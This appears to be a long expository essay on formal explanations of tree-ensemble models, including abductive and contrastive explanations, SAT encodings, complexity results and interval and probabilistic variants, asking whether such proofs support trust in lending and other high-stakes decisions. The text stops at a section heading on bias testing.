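# Whether Formal Guarantees about Explanations of Tree-Based Models Can Support Trust in High-Stakes Decisions

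## Tree-based models, their explanations and the case for formal guarantees

Tree-based models are machine-learning models that reach a prediction through a series of simple tests on the facts of a case, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain sum. People use them to help decide loans, diagnoses, and police and court matters. A single small tree is easy to read, but most models in use combine many trees, often hundreds, which no one can follow by eye. The people who run such a model or are affected by its decisions therefore depend on software to explain individual predictions. The most popular explanation programs, including LIME and SHAP, give no proof that their output is true of the model. Since about 2018, computer scientists have been building programs that do. A further question is whether such a proof gives a doctor, a loan applicant, a defendant, an auditor or a court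 good reason to trust or contest a decision.

### Trees, forests and boosted trees

A decision tree works like a flow chart. Each question concerns one feature (an input to the model), and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A learning algorithm chooses the questions using past cases with known outcomes. At each step, it looks for the question that best separates cases with different outcomes, such as borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted.

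A random forest consists of many such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the past cases. In the simplest version, the trees vote and the majority wins. For example, a made-up loan forest might have three trees and four yes/no features: I (good income), D (low debt), J (long employment) and H (homeowner). Applicant A has "no" for all four. Applicant B has low debt and long employment, but neither a good income nor a home.

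| | Approves if | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | I and D | refuse | refuse |
| Tree 2 | D and J | refuse | approve |
| Tree 3 | I or H | refuse | refuse |
| Majority | at least two trees approve | refuse, 3 to 0 | refuse, 2 to 1 |

Four yes/no features can describe sixteen different applicants, and this forest approves five of them. The sixteen combinations are the model's feature space, which contains every combination of values the model accepts, including any that no real person has.

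Boosted models add up their trees' scores, whereas forests count votes. The software grows the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. *PDx* (2025) describes the procedure for a digital lending model built with XGBoost, a boosting program. Each new tree's output is multiplied by a constant called the learning rate and added to the applicant's score, and the final total determines the decision. Adding scores can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose the three loan trees belonged to a boosted model in which tree 2 adds 1.5 to B's score while trees 1 and 3 subtract 0.4 and 0.6. The total is 0.5, so with a cut-off at zero B gets the loan, although two of the three trees lowered B's score.

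### Where such models stand today

Tree ensembles became the usual choice for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a bank's customer file. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, found that they outperformed neural networks on medium-sized tables. Part of the reason is that trees use tests such as "income above 40,000?", which depend only on the order of the values, so a few enormous incomes do not disturb them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, found that boosted trees did best on tables with features skewed in this way and ran significantly faster than neural networks.

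Tree-based models no longer have a general lead in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compared models at their default settings across 1,815 datasets and found boosted trees best on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9%, and an early version of TabPFN on 34.5%. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables so that it can predict on a new table without the usual fitting. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the maker's report on its latest version, foundation models dominate the standard TabArena benchmark. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, found trees and conventional neural networks still ahead in June 2026 on very large tables and on "grouped" data, where a model has to predict for a hospital or country absent from its training data. By September the new TabPFN had narrowed those gaps, and its strongest rivals on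 such data were conventional networks.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported uses of AI. Transformer models, the family behind chatbots, came second at 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees. These uses range from fraud detection to internal operations, so the figures don't show what lenders use to make credit decisions. In regulated retail lending, the default is still logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a fixed weight, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). A lender can show those weights to a regulator as a scorecard. A model made of hundreds of boosted trees has no such table, and explanation software is meant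 to make up for that.

### Heuristic and formal explanations

LIME fits a simple weighted formula that approximates the model near one case, and reports the weights. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages how much the prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, over all combinations of the other features. Both produce a feature attribution, a score for each feature's share in the prediction. Anchors instead returns a short list of feature values as the reason. All three give heuristic explanations, which come without proof that the stated reasons are enough to determine the prediction. SHAP is widely used in industry. The Bank of England found that 64% of firms using AI applied it or a closely related method, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its use with tree ensembles as increasingly common in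 credit research. Tree SHAP, a fast version, works directly on the trees.

Formal explanations come from logical reasoning over the whole model, and there are two main kinds. An abductive explanation shows why the model made a prediction. It is a minimal set of the applicant's own feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For applicant B that set is "no good income, not a homeowner". Tree 1 votes to refuse anyone without a good income, and tree 3 votes to refuse anyone with neither a good income nor a home. That makes two votes out of three, so debt and employment can't change the result. The set is minimal because neither value guarantees refusal by itself. An applicant without a good income is still approved by trees 2 and 3 if they have low debt, long employment and a house. Trees 1 and 3 approve an applicant who doesn't own a home but has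 low debt and a good income.

A contrastive explanation answers "why not?" with a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values and everything else stayed fixed. B has two such explanations. A good income alone would bring approval by three votes to none, and a home alone would bring it by two to one.

With sixteen possible applicants, a reader can check this by hand. A real forest has far too many combinations for that, so programs translate the trees into logical constraints and search for a counterexample. If none exists, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's behaviour, whether or not the model's predictions are correct.

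### The argument of 2022

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (explainable AI), argue for treating such proofs as a foundation of trust. They reason that high-risk uses of AI call for systems people can trust, and that trust requires explanations guaranteed to be sound. They add that formal methods offer this guarantee and the best-known methods do not, and conclude that formal explanation is "the only viable alternative" where the stakes are high.

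A fictional example shows what goes wrong when explanations lack formal guarantees. Two friends, Bessie and Clive, apply to the same bank for a loan, and the bank approves Bessie but declines Clive. The bank's AI explains Clive's rejection by his age, which is between 30 and 45, and his income, which is between 50,000 and 70,000. Bessie is baffled because she received exactly the same explanation for her approval. Clive then sets out to sue every bank that uses the system.

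The same absurdity can arise with the loan forest. Suppose a heuristic program explains B's refusal by "no good income". A neighbour who matches B in everything except owning a home has no good income either, yet the forest approves the neighbour. The stated reason applies to both people, so it cannot explain why the forest treated them differently. An abductive explanation rules this out by definition. If "no good income, not a homeowner" forces refusal, the forest refuses everyone with those two values. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that such clashes have occurred with real datasets.

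The story is effective, though Clive found the fault only because he happened to compare notes with Bessie. An applicant alone with a letter cannot tell a sound explanation from an unsound one, which strengthens the case for a guarantee from the outset. However, the story assumes that a reason ought to be sufficient, and people often explain decisions without claiming this. A loan officer who mentions someone's income may mean only that it counted against them, which can be true even if another applicant with the same income succeeded.

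The same objection applies to a later, more technical version of the argument. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, argues that explanations without rigour foster distrust in high-risk settings, and works through a small tree with three features and a numerical output. In the case examined, the value of the first feature fixes the output at 1/2, whatever the values of the other two. Yet the exact SHAP scores are 0 for the first feature and −0.0625 and −0.25 for the others. Anyone who used these scores to judge what determined the output would pick the wrong features, and sampling error can't be the cause because the scores are exact. A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores divide up the difference between this output and the model's average output of 13/16, and they do add up to exactly that difference. Both sides can be right about the arithmetic, but a reader who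 sees a zero will probably take it to mean that the feature did not matter.

A second story in the 2022 paper concerns a branch manager, Mrs. Long, whose bank has bought an "interpretable" model, one that people are supposed to be able to read directly. Its explanations are needlessly long, and applicants complain. The story illustrates a problem with explaining a decision tree's output by listing every test on the path through the tree. A tree might first test for long employment and then, on either branch, refuse anyone without a good income. The path for such a refusal includes the employment test, which had no effect on the outcome. An abductive explanation leaves it out. Formal analysis can therefore be useful even for a single tree, which people can read directly.

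Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge limits to formal explanations. Their definitions treat every point in feature space as possible, including combinations of feature values that could never occur. The explanations can be too long for people to take in. Computing them was already practical for large random forests and boosted trees but did not scale to neural networks, which is one reason so much of the research concerns trees. Marques-Silva reports methods for neural networks that are faster because they guarantee the explanation only for inputs near the one being explained. The latest TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, has 220 million parameters. If banks and hospitals move to models of that kind for their accuracy, they will probably lose the guarantees now available for trees.

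### From proof to trust

Neither story is evidence about how real applicants or loan officers respond to a sound explanation. Getting from soundness to trust requires an account of trust, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a useful one. On this account, trust involves risk, because the person accepts being vulnerable to what the system does. Trust also concerns something specific, which the paper calls a contract. For example, a loan officer relies on a credit model to keep bad debts down, while an applicant hopes it will not turn down someone who deserves the loan. The same explanation might therefore reassure the loan officer and do nothing for the applicant.

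Their central distinction is between warranted and unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted when the system's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. Confidence that comes from a polished screen design is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. They suggest measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse, and measuring again. If trust does not change, it did not depend on the model's quality. From here on, "warranted trust" means reliance that matches how reliable a system is, and "felt trust" means only the sense of confidence. An explanation labelled "proved" could easily raise felt trust without changing warranted trust.

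Jacovi and colleagues also hold that explaining a model does not by itself produce warranted trust. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to agree with what the user already considers good reasoning. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task and still not know whether the branches make sense. Trust can also be warranted without any explanation, by a track record on cases that resemble future ones. A hospital might reasonably rely on a well-tested model that nobody can explain, so the claim that trust requires sound explanations is harder to defend than it looks.

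Together, the 2022 argument and this account of trust imply that six conditions must hold before a proof gives someone good reason to rely on a decision or to challenge it, and the mathematics establishes only the first.

1. The statement is true of the model. "No good income, not a homeowner" must bring refusal under all four combinations of debt and employment.

2. The software and the deployed model match the proof. The program that computes explanations may contain errors, or the bank may have retrained its forest last night. A clerk's rule might have overridden the vote. The proof then holds for a model that did not make the decision.

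3. The explanation given is a relevant one. A decision can have several correct explanations, and somebody chooses which to hand over. B, who wants a loan, has more use for the contrastive kind. An auditor looking for discrimination has a different need, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raise themselves: to know whether gender appears in any explanation of a refusal at all.

4. The reader infers only what follows. B's abductive explanation leaves out debt, and B might conclude that debt is of no interest to the bank. In fact the forest approves nobody without low debt. If B now borrows heavily to buy a house, the forest will refuse B again, this time because trees 1 and 2 both vote no. The contrastive explanation was correct all along, but it promised approval only if everything else stayed the same.

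5. The reader then decides or contests better. Loan officers would have to catch more of the model's mistakes, or applicants find better grounds for an appeal. Feeling well informed is not enough.

6. The model itself deserves reliance. Home ownership may be a poor guide to who repays, or the forest may have learned its rules from years of unfair refusals. The proof would be just as valid. An applicant who wants to contest the decision can put up with failure here, and may even depend on it: a faithful explanation that exposes a bad rule gives good grounds for distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues count among the proper aims of explanation.

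## Proofs: what a formal explanation guarantees and how it is computed

The first of the six conditions is that an explanation is true of the model. Computer scientists establish this using two exact definitions, one for each kind of formal explanation, and programs that check a candidate explanation against every input the model accepts.

### The two definitions

Both definitions treat the model as a function κ (the Greek letter kappa), which takes a complete set of feature values and returns a class such as "approve" or "refuse". Let v stand for the values in the case at hand, c for the class the model gives it, and F for the feature space. A set of features X is sufficient for the prediction if

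∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

A set of features X is an abductive explanation of a case if every possible input that has the same values as the case on all the features in X is put in the same class by the model, and if this would no longer hold after removing any one feature from X.

A set of features Y can change the prediction if

∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

A set Y passes this second test if at least one possible input matches this case on every feature outside Y and the model puts that input in a different class. A contrastive explanation is a set Y that passes the test but would fail it if any one of its features were removed. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two formulas to random forests and boosted trees.

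The formulas differ most in their first symbols, which mean "for every" in the abductive formula and "there is at least one" in the contrastive one. An abductive explanation therefore covers everyone who shares the listed values. A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new values of the listed features would change the outcome, without specifying them. If age is the only listed feature, some other age would change the outcome, but perhaps not the age the applicant will reach next year. For this reason, Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, warns against equating contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe a specific alternative case, usually one close to the original.

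"Minimal" means that no feature in the set is superfluous, though a different set with fewer features may exist.

Applicant A from the loan forest, for example, has "no" for all four features. Checking all sixteen possible applicants shows that the forest approves only people with low debt who also have either a good income or both long employment and a home. It therefore refuses A, and this refusal has three abductive explanations and two contrastive ones.

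| Abductive: each set forces refusal | Contrastive: changing each set could bring approval |
|---|---|
| {D}: high debt | {I, D}: income and debt |
| {I, J}: low income, no long employment | {D, J, H}: debt, employment and home |
| {I, H}: low income, not a homeowner | |

"High debt" is a complete and correct reason for the refusal, since the forest refuses all eight possible applicants who have it. But paying off the debt would not be enough to get A the loan. If only the debt changed, all three trees would still vote to refuse, because A has a low income, no long employment and no home. The abductive explanation guarantees refusal as long as the debt stays high, but it doesn't cover what happens when the debt falls. The contrastive explanations do. Both include debt and something else, so A can't get the loan without lowering the debt and changing at least one other feature.

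### How each kind determines the other

To win approval, A has to remove every sufficient ground for refusal at once. Changing income and debt does this because the new debt removes the first ground in the table and the new income removes the other two. The set {I, D} is called a hitting set of the abductive explanations because it shares at least one feature with each of them. It is minimal because neither feature appears in all of them. The only other minimal hitting set is {D, J, H}, A's other contrastive explanation.

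The relation also holds in reverse. A set that shares a feature with both {I, D} and {D, J, H} must contain either D, or I together with J or H. The minimal such sets are {D}, {I, J} and {I, H}, which are the three abductive explanations.

This is true of any model. Suppose that fixing the features in a set X forces the prediction, and that changing those in a set Y can change it. If X and Y had no feature in common, the prediction could change while X stayed fixed, which is a contradiction. So every sufficient set overlaps with every contrastive explanation. Now take any set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation. The features outside it can't contain a whole contrastive explanation, so changing them can't change the prediction, and the set is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the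 minimal hitting sets. The same argument works with the roles of the two kinds of explanation exchanged.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established the result for machine-learning models, building on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. A program that has found all explanations of one kind can use it to derive all those of the other. The result also means, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out, that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. An auditor who wants to know whether gender figures in any explanation of a refusal therefore has to search only one of the two kinds.

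### Finding one explanation by deletion

The standard algorithm for an abductive explanation starts with all the features of the case, which trivially force the prediction, and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step it lets one feature vary and checks whether the model could return a different class. The feature stays if it could; otherwise the algorithm removes it permanently. For applicant A, testing the features in the order I, D, J, H goes as follows.

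| Feature tested | Features held at A's values | Could the forest approve? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | D, J, H | No: debt is high | Drop I |
| D | J, H | Yes: with a good income and low debt | Keep D |
| J | D, H | No: debt is high | Drop J |
| H | D | No: debt is high | Drop H |

What remains is {D}, "high debt".

In the order D, I, J, H, the same algorithm gives a different answer. It first releases debt while holding income, employment and home at "no". The forest refuses whatever the debt, so the algorithm drops debt. Next it releases income, and keeps it because an applicant with a good income and low debt would get the loan. It drops employment because low income and no home are enough for trees 1 and 3 to refuse. It keeps home ownership because an applicant with a low income but low debt, long employment and a home would get the loan. The result is {I, H}, "low income and not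 a homeowner". Both answers are correct, and which one A receives depends on the feature order, an arbitrary setting in the software.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the features because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that if a set of values forces the prediction, so does any set that contains it. A feature the algorithm had to keep while many others were still fixed therefore can't become unnecessary later, when fewer are fixed. The algorithm makes one check per feature, however many combinations of values there are.

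To find a contrastive explanation, the algorithm instead starts with every feature free to change and tries to fix them one at a time. It keeps a feature fixed only if changing the features still free could produce a different class. In the order I, D, J, H, it first fixes A's low income, because low debt, long employment and a home would still bring approval. It can't fix any of the other three without ruling out approval, so it returns {D, J, H}.

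### Turning a forest into a logic problem

Each step of the algorithm involves a question about every input that shares certain values. Programs translate that question into a SAT (satisfiability) problem, which is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false. A SAT solver looks for a way to set the variables that makes the whole formula true.

The loan forest needs a variable for each feature and one for each tree's vote:

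- t₁ is true exactly when I and D are true.
- t₂ is true exactly when D and J are true.
- t₃ is true exactly when I or H is true.
- At least two of t₁, t₂ and t₃ are true.

The first three lines describe the trees. The fourth requires approval, the opposite of the decision being explained. To test whether "high debt" is sufficient, the program adds a fifth line that sets D to false. Then t₁ and t₂ must both be false, which leaves at most one vote for approval. The fourth line can't hold, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

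That answer proves that this forest refuses a loan to every possible applicant with high debt. A single fact about D settled two trees, whatever the applicant's income, employment or housing, so the solver didn't have to check such applicants one by one. Solvers get their speed from chains of deductions like this one. If the program holds only J and H at "no", the solver answers "satisfiable" and returns the example of an applicant with a good income and low debt, whom trees 1 and 3 approve.

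When the answer is "satisfiable", the solver provides an example, and anyone can run the forest on it to check that the forest approves. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to verify because it comes with no example. The user has to rely on the solver or, if the solver records its deductions, on a second program that checks them. The user also has to rely on the formula accurately translating the forest.

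Real models use numbers as well as yes/no features, but a tree only compares each number with thresholds. If the trees in a model compare income only with 20,000 and 40,000, then every income between those two figures leads to the same prediction, other things being equal. The program has to check only three income bands instead of every possible income, and the proof is still exact.

A proof must also account for how the trees combine their outputs. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, each tree in a random forest gives a probability for every class, and the library averages these probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose two trees each give approval a probability of 51% and a third gives it 1%. Approval would win a vote by two to one, but its average probability is about 34%, so averaging leads to a refusal. A proof about the voting version could be valid and still not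 apply to the model in use. Izza and colleagues (2026) say they know of no earlier encoding of the averaging version in pure propositional logic, and they supply one.

The method uses MaxSAT, an extension of SAT for problems with weights. Some parts of the formula must hold, as in SAT, while others carry weights, and the solver looks for the solution with the highest total weight. For each rival class, it looks for the largest lead that class could have over the predicted one while the features in the candidate explanation keep their values. If the largest lead is negative for every rival, the prediction can't change. The solver can stop as soon as it knows whether the largest lead is negative, without calculating the exact lead.

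Answer set programming is an alternative to SAT in which the programmer states rules and a solver lists every solution that obeys them. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) apply it to tree models in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*. This approach makes it easier to express a user's preferences, such as leaving out a certain feature, and to list all explanations, but they found that it scaled poorly to large forests. They also compute "majority" explanations, which must force more than half of the trees, each on its own, to vote for the predicted class. Such an explanation is always sufficient for the forest, but it can include unneeded features, because a smaller set may guarantee the same prediction with different trees making up the majority for different inputs.

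### A boosted model with three classes

Izza and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. They trained an XGBoost model on the iris dataset, a standard teaching collection of flower measurements, to classify each flower as setosa, versicolor or virginica. The model has two trees for each species. It adds up the two trees' scores and predicts the species with the highest total. For a flower with sepals 5.1 cm long and 3.5 cm wide, and petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, the totals are 0.72284 for setosa, −0.40355 for versicolor and −0.41645 for virginica, so the model predicts setosa.

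The petal length of 1.4 cm is enough by itself to guarantee that prediction, and it is the flower's only abductive explanation. Both setosa trees test only whether the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm, so setosa's total stays at 0.72284 whatever the other measurements are. Both virginica trees first test whether the petal is shorter than 4.75 cm and, if it is, test nothing else, so virginica's total stays at −0.41645. Only versicolor's total can change. Its first tree contributes at most 0.36131 and its second at most 0.27994, for a maximum of 0.64125. Versicolor's best possible lead over setosa is therefore −0.08159, and virginica's is far lower, so neither can overtake setosa.

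The hitting-set relation implies that petal length is also the only contrastive explanation, and the trees confirm this. If the other three measurements stay the same, the model predicts versicolor for a petal from 2.45 cm up to 4.75 cm, and virginica for a longer one.

The example also shows that the guarantee covers only the predicted class, not the model's confidence in it. For the actual flower, setosa leads versicolor by more than 1.1 points. For another flower with the same petal length but narrower sepals, the lead can fall to 0.08, and the explanation applies equally to both. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) therefore extends the method to boosted models' confidence in their predictions. The difference matters to a lender that uses the score to set the interest rate as well as to approve or refuse a loan, because an explanation that guarantees approval may leave the rate unconstrained.

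### How hard the problem is

For a single decision tree, checking an explanation is easy. The fixed values are sufficient if they block the path to every leaf (an end point of the tree) that gives a different prediction, and a program can check each of these leaves in turn. With this check, the deletion algorithm finds an abductive explanation in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proved that a program can list all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction in polynomial time. No program can do this for abductive explanations, because a single prediction can have exponentially many of them.

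Explaining an ensemble of trees differs from explaining a single tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) combines known results and new proofs for five tasks.

| Task | Single tree | Forest or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | NP-complete |
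| Find the smallest abductive explanation | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that keep the prediction | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Compute exact SHAP scores for the predicted class | polynomial | #P-hard |

NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but every known method of finding them can take exponentially long in the worst case. With coNP-complete problems, a "no" is quick to check. For example, one approved applicant with high debt would refute the claim that high debt is sufficient for denial, but confirming it requires ruling out all such applicants. Σ₂ᵖ problems combine both difficulties, because a program has to find a small set and then rule out every counterexample to it. #P problems involve counting solutions, which researchers believe is even harder.

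Izza and colleagues add that deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's or boosted model's prediction is Dᴾ-complete. Problems in Dᴾ combine a coNP question with an NP question. Here, the coNP question is whether the set is sufficient for the prediction, and the NP question is whether every feature in it is needed for it to be sufficient.

Their proof converts any rule that consists of alternatives into a forest. An example of such a rule is "approve if income is good and debt is low, or if debt is low, employment is long and the applicant owns a home". Each alternative gets one small tree, which votes yes when that alternative holds. The proof then adds trees that always vote yes, one fewer than the number of alternatives. These constant votes are one short of a majority, so the forest predicts yes exactly when at least one alternative holds. Questions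 about rules of this form were already known to be hard, so they are hard for forests too. Each tree is trivial on its own, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the voting.

Bassan and colleagues confirm this suspicion by varying the size and the number of the trees separately. All five tasks stay hard even if no tree exceeds some constant size. If the number of trees is fixed instead, every task in the table becomes polynomial except finding the smallest abductive explanation, which is hard even for one tree. Finding an abductive explanation that is merely minimal also becomes polynomial. A program can go through every way of choosing one leaf from each tree and check whether any input reaches all the chosen leaves. Three trees with eight leaves each give 512 choices, but a hundred such trees give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

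Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who care about explanations to use fewer, deeper trees, whereas boosting programs typically grow many shallow ones. Izza and colleagues acknowledge that part of their encoding can grow exponentially, but they consider this harmless because the trees they explain are at most three to eight levels deep.

The hardness result in the last row of the table applies to the class an ensemble outputs after the vote or cut-off. Tree SHAP can routinely handle large ensembles because it explains the sum of the trees' scores instead. A feature's share of that sum is the sum of its shares in each tree, so it can be computed one tree at a time. A lender who uses Tree SHAP therefore gets a fast explanation of the score, but not an exact explanation of the decision.

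All these results describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists assume, no algorithm can be fast on every forest. A solver may still be fast on the forests that banks and hospitals train, but that has to be measured.

### Ranges instead of exact values

An abductive explanation uses the exact values of the case. If a model classifies a patient as at risk and the explanation is "height 1.82 m, weight 90 kg", the guarantee covers only people of exactly that height and weight. Interval explanations, which researchers call "inflated", widen each value to a range that still guarantees the same prediction, such as a height of 1.80 to 2.50 m and a weight of 90 to 150 kg.

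Some ranges can be widened without a new proof. The lowest petal-length threshold in any tree of the iris model is 2.45 cm, so the proof for a length of 1.4 cm also covers every other length up to that threshold. Widening the range further takes more proofs. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, search for the widest possible ranges using two solvers. The first proposes the largest set of ranges not yet excluded, starting with the entire feature space. The second looks for an input inside those ranges with a different prediction. If it finds one, the first solver must avoid that input in future proposals. The search ends when the second solver finds no such input.

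One of their examples is a model that reports high risk for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kg, the widest explanation is "aged 60 to 80 and weighing 80 to 150 kg", where 80 years and 150 kg are the upper limits of the feature space. Ranges improve contrastive explanations even more. Without a range, the contrastive explanation is just "age", which doesn't show which ages would change the prediction. Adding the range makes it "an age below 60". *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023), which introduced explanations with ranges, showed that the hitting-set relation between the two kinds of explanation still holds.

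Ranges keep the full guarantee, but they leave no neutral standard for choosing among explanations, because widening one range can mean narrowing another. Suppose the model also reports high risk for anyone aged at least 50 who weighs at least 100 kg. A 65-year-old weighing 105 kg then has two explanations that cannot be widened further: "at least 60 years and 80 kg" and "at least 50 years and 100 kg". The standard measure of generality is the share of the feature space an explanation covers, which treats all values as equally common. If ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg, the first explanation covers about 23% of the space and the second 25%, so the second counts as more general. But if few patients weigh over 100 kg, the first describes more actual people. The 2025 paper also offers a measure that weights each range by its share of the training data, so someone has to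 choose which measure to use.

In tests with random forests on twelve numerical datasets, the widest ranges covered on average two to ten times as much of the feature space as ordinary interval explanations on half of the datasets, and only somewhat more on the rest. Coverage rose from 0.39% to 4.20% on a dataset about liver disorders, but only from 9.65% to 9.85% on iris. Finding the widest ranges requires a search that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of bands into which the thresholds divide them.

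### Explanations that hold most of the time

A guarantee without exceptions can require a long list of features. Probabilistic explanations shorten the list by allowing some exceptions. As Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define them, a set S is sufficient at level δ (delta) if

Pr(κ(z) = c | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ≥ δ

This means that, among inputs z that share the case's values on the features in S, the model gives the same prediction with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary guarantee, at least when there are finitely many inputs and each has a nonzero probability.

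Applicant B, whose only abductive explanation is "low income and not a homeowner", shows the problem that exceptions can cause. The forest refuses seven of the eight possible applicants with a low income. If all eight are equally likely, "low income" alone is sufficient at the 85% level. But the one exception is B's homeowning neighbour, so the shorter explanation brings back the clash between Bessie and Clive, now with a known probability.

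The probability also depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If many people with low incomes are retired homeowners with no debts and long careers, the exception may account for far more than one in eight. A probabilistic guarantee therefore depends on both the model and an assumed population, whereas the ordinary guarantee requires no assumption about the population.

Once exceptions are allowed, the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal explanation, because adding a feature to a set that passes the test can make it fail. B's low income alone gives a refusal rate of 7/8. Adding low debt lowers the rate to 3/4, adding long employment lowers it to 1/2, and adding the lack of a home raises it to 1. At the 85% level, testing B's features in the order J, H, D, I leaves "low income and not a homeowner", although "low income" by itself would have passed. To be sure of a minimal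 answer, a program may have to examine all the subsets. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proved that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is hard even for a single tree, for which finding an ordinary minimal explanation is easy.

In practice, researchers use approximations. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) run the deletion algorithm anyway and estimate each probability by sampling random inputs. For random forests with a threshold of 95%, the explanations became much shorter on most of 17 datasets. Their average length fell from 12.3 features to 3.2 on German credit data and from 7.9 to 5.8 on a recidivism dataset. The measured probabilities averaged between 96% and 99%.

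A loan officer can read out a list of three features to an applicant, but hardly a list of twelve. The shorter list is uncertain in two ways, however. The threshold permits a share of exceptions, and that share is estimated by sampling, so the estimate itself may be off. Estimating one probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 random inputs, and this shows only that the explanation probably holds for about the required share of cases. Anchors, a heuristic method, also uses sampling to look for short rules that hold with high probability, so the gap between formal and heuristic explanations is much narrower here than for ordinary abductive ones.

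For contrastive explanations, a threshold has the opposite effect and makes the claim stronger. The ordinary definition requires only that one combination of new values changes the outcome. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes a probabilistic version in which changing the features must alter the prediction with more than a set probability. Of A's four possible combinations of income and debt, only one brings approval, so {I, D} would fail at a threshold of 50%, even though it meets the ordinary definition.

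Bassan, Huang and Katz avoid the hardness by explaining the model as a whole instead of a single decision. They look for a set of features whose values determine the prediction with high probability, averaged over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers this average, though it can lower the probability for an individual input. If the probabilities are computed from a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal set in polynomial time, even for tree ensembles. Such a set may help an auditor but is of little use to an applicant, because features that determine most decisions may not include the one that determined theirs.

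## Proofs: several correct explanations of one decision, and who chooses among them

Applicant A's refusal has three abductive explanations: "high debt", "low income and no long employment", and "low income and not a homeowner". Each is provably correct, so the bank could give A only "high debt", never mention home ownership, and still say nothing false. The bank controls which explanation A receives by setting the feature order in the deletion algorithm.

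The choice of explanation affects what A does next. A letter that cites high debt suggests paying it off, while one that cites home ownership might lead A to ask why the bank holds renting against people, and perhaps to complain. The bank may be especially reluctant to send the explanation that is most useful to A.

### How many explanations real decisions have

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, counted the explanations of decisions made by single trees. They trained trees on ten public datasets, took up to 1,000 test cases from each dataset, and gave their program 60 seconds per case to list every abductive explanation. The table shows the average number of explanations per decision for five of the datasets.

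| Dataset | Features in the tree | Abductive | Shortest abductive only | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas (reoffending) | 8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| adult (income) | 13 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| spambase (spam email) | 37 | 35.8 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| nomao (place records) | 86 | 1,640.8 | 2.4 | 38.6 |
| gisette (handwritten digits) | 111 | 3,288.4 | 95.5 | 31.8 |

An average of 1.7 on compas means that at least a quarter of those decisions had only one abductive explanation, which left no choice. A typical gisette decision had thousands. The true averages for nomao and gisette are probably higher, because the reported averages leave out 156 nomao cases and 486 gisette cases on which the program ran out of time. Darwiche and Ji did not count explanations for forests, which may have more because they combine many trees.

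Requiring the bank to send the shortest explanation would narrow the choice, but it would not be neutral. A's shortest explanation is "high debt", which leaves out home ownership.

On the larger trees, decisions have far fewer contrastive explanations than abductive ones, because each leaf with a different prediction contributes at most one contrastive explanation. It is therefore realistic to ask a bank that uses a single tree for a complete list of contrastive explanations, although few applicants would read a list of 39.

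### A test for bias

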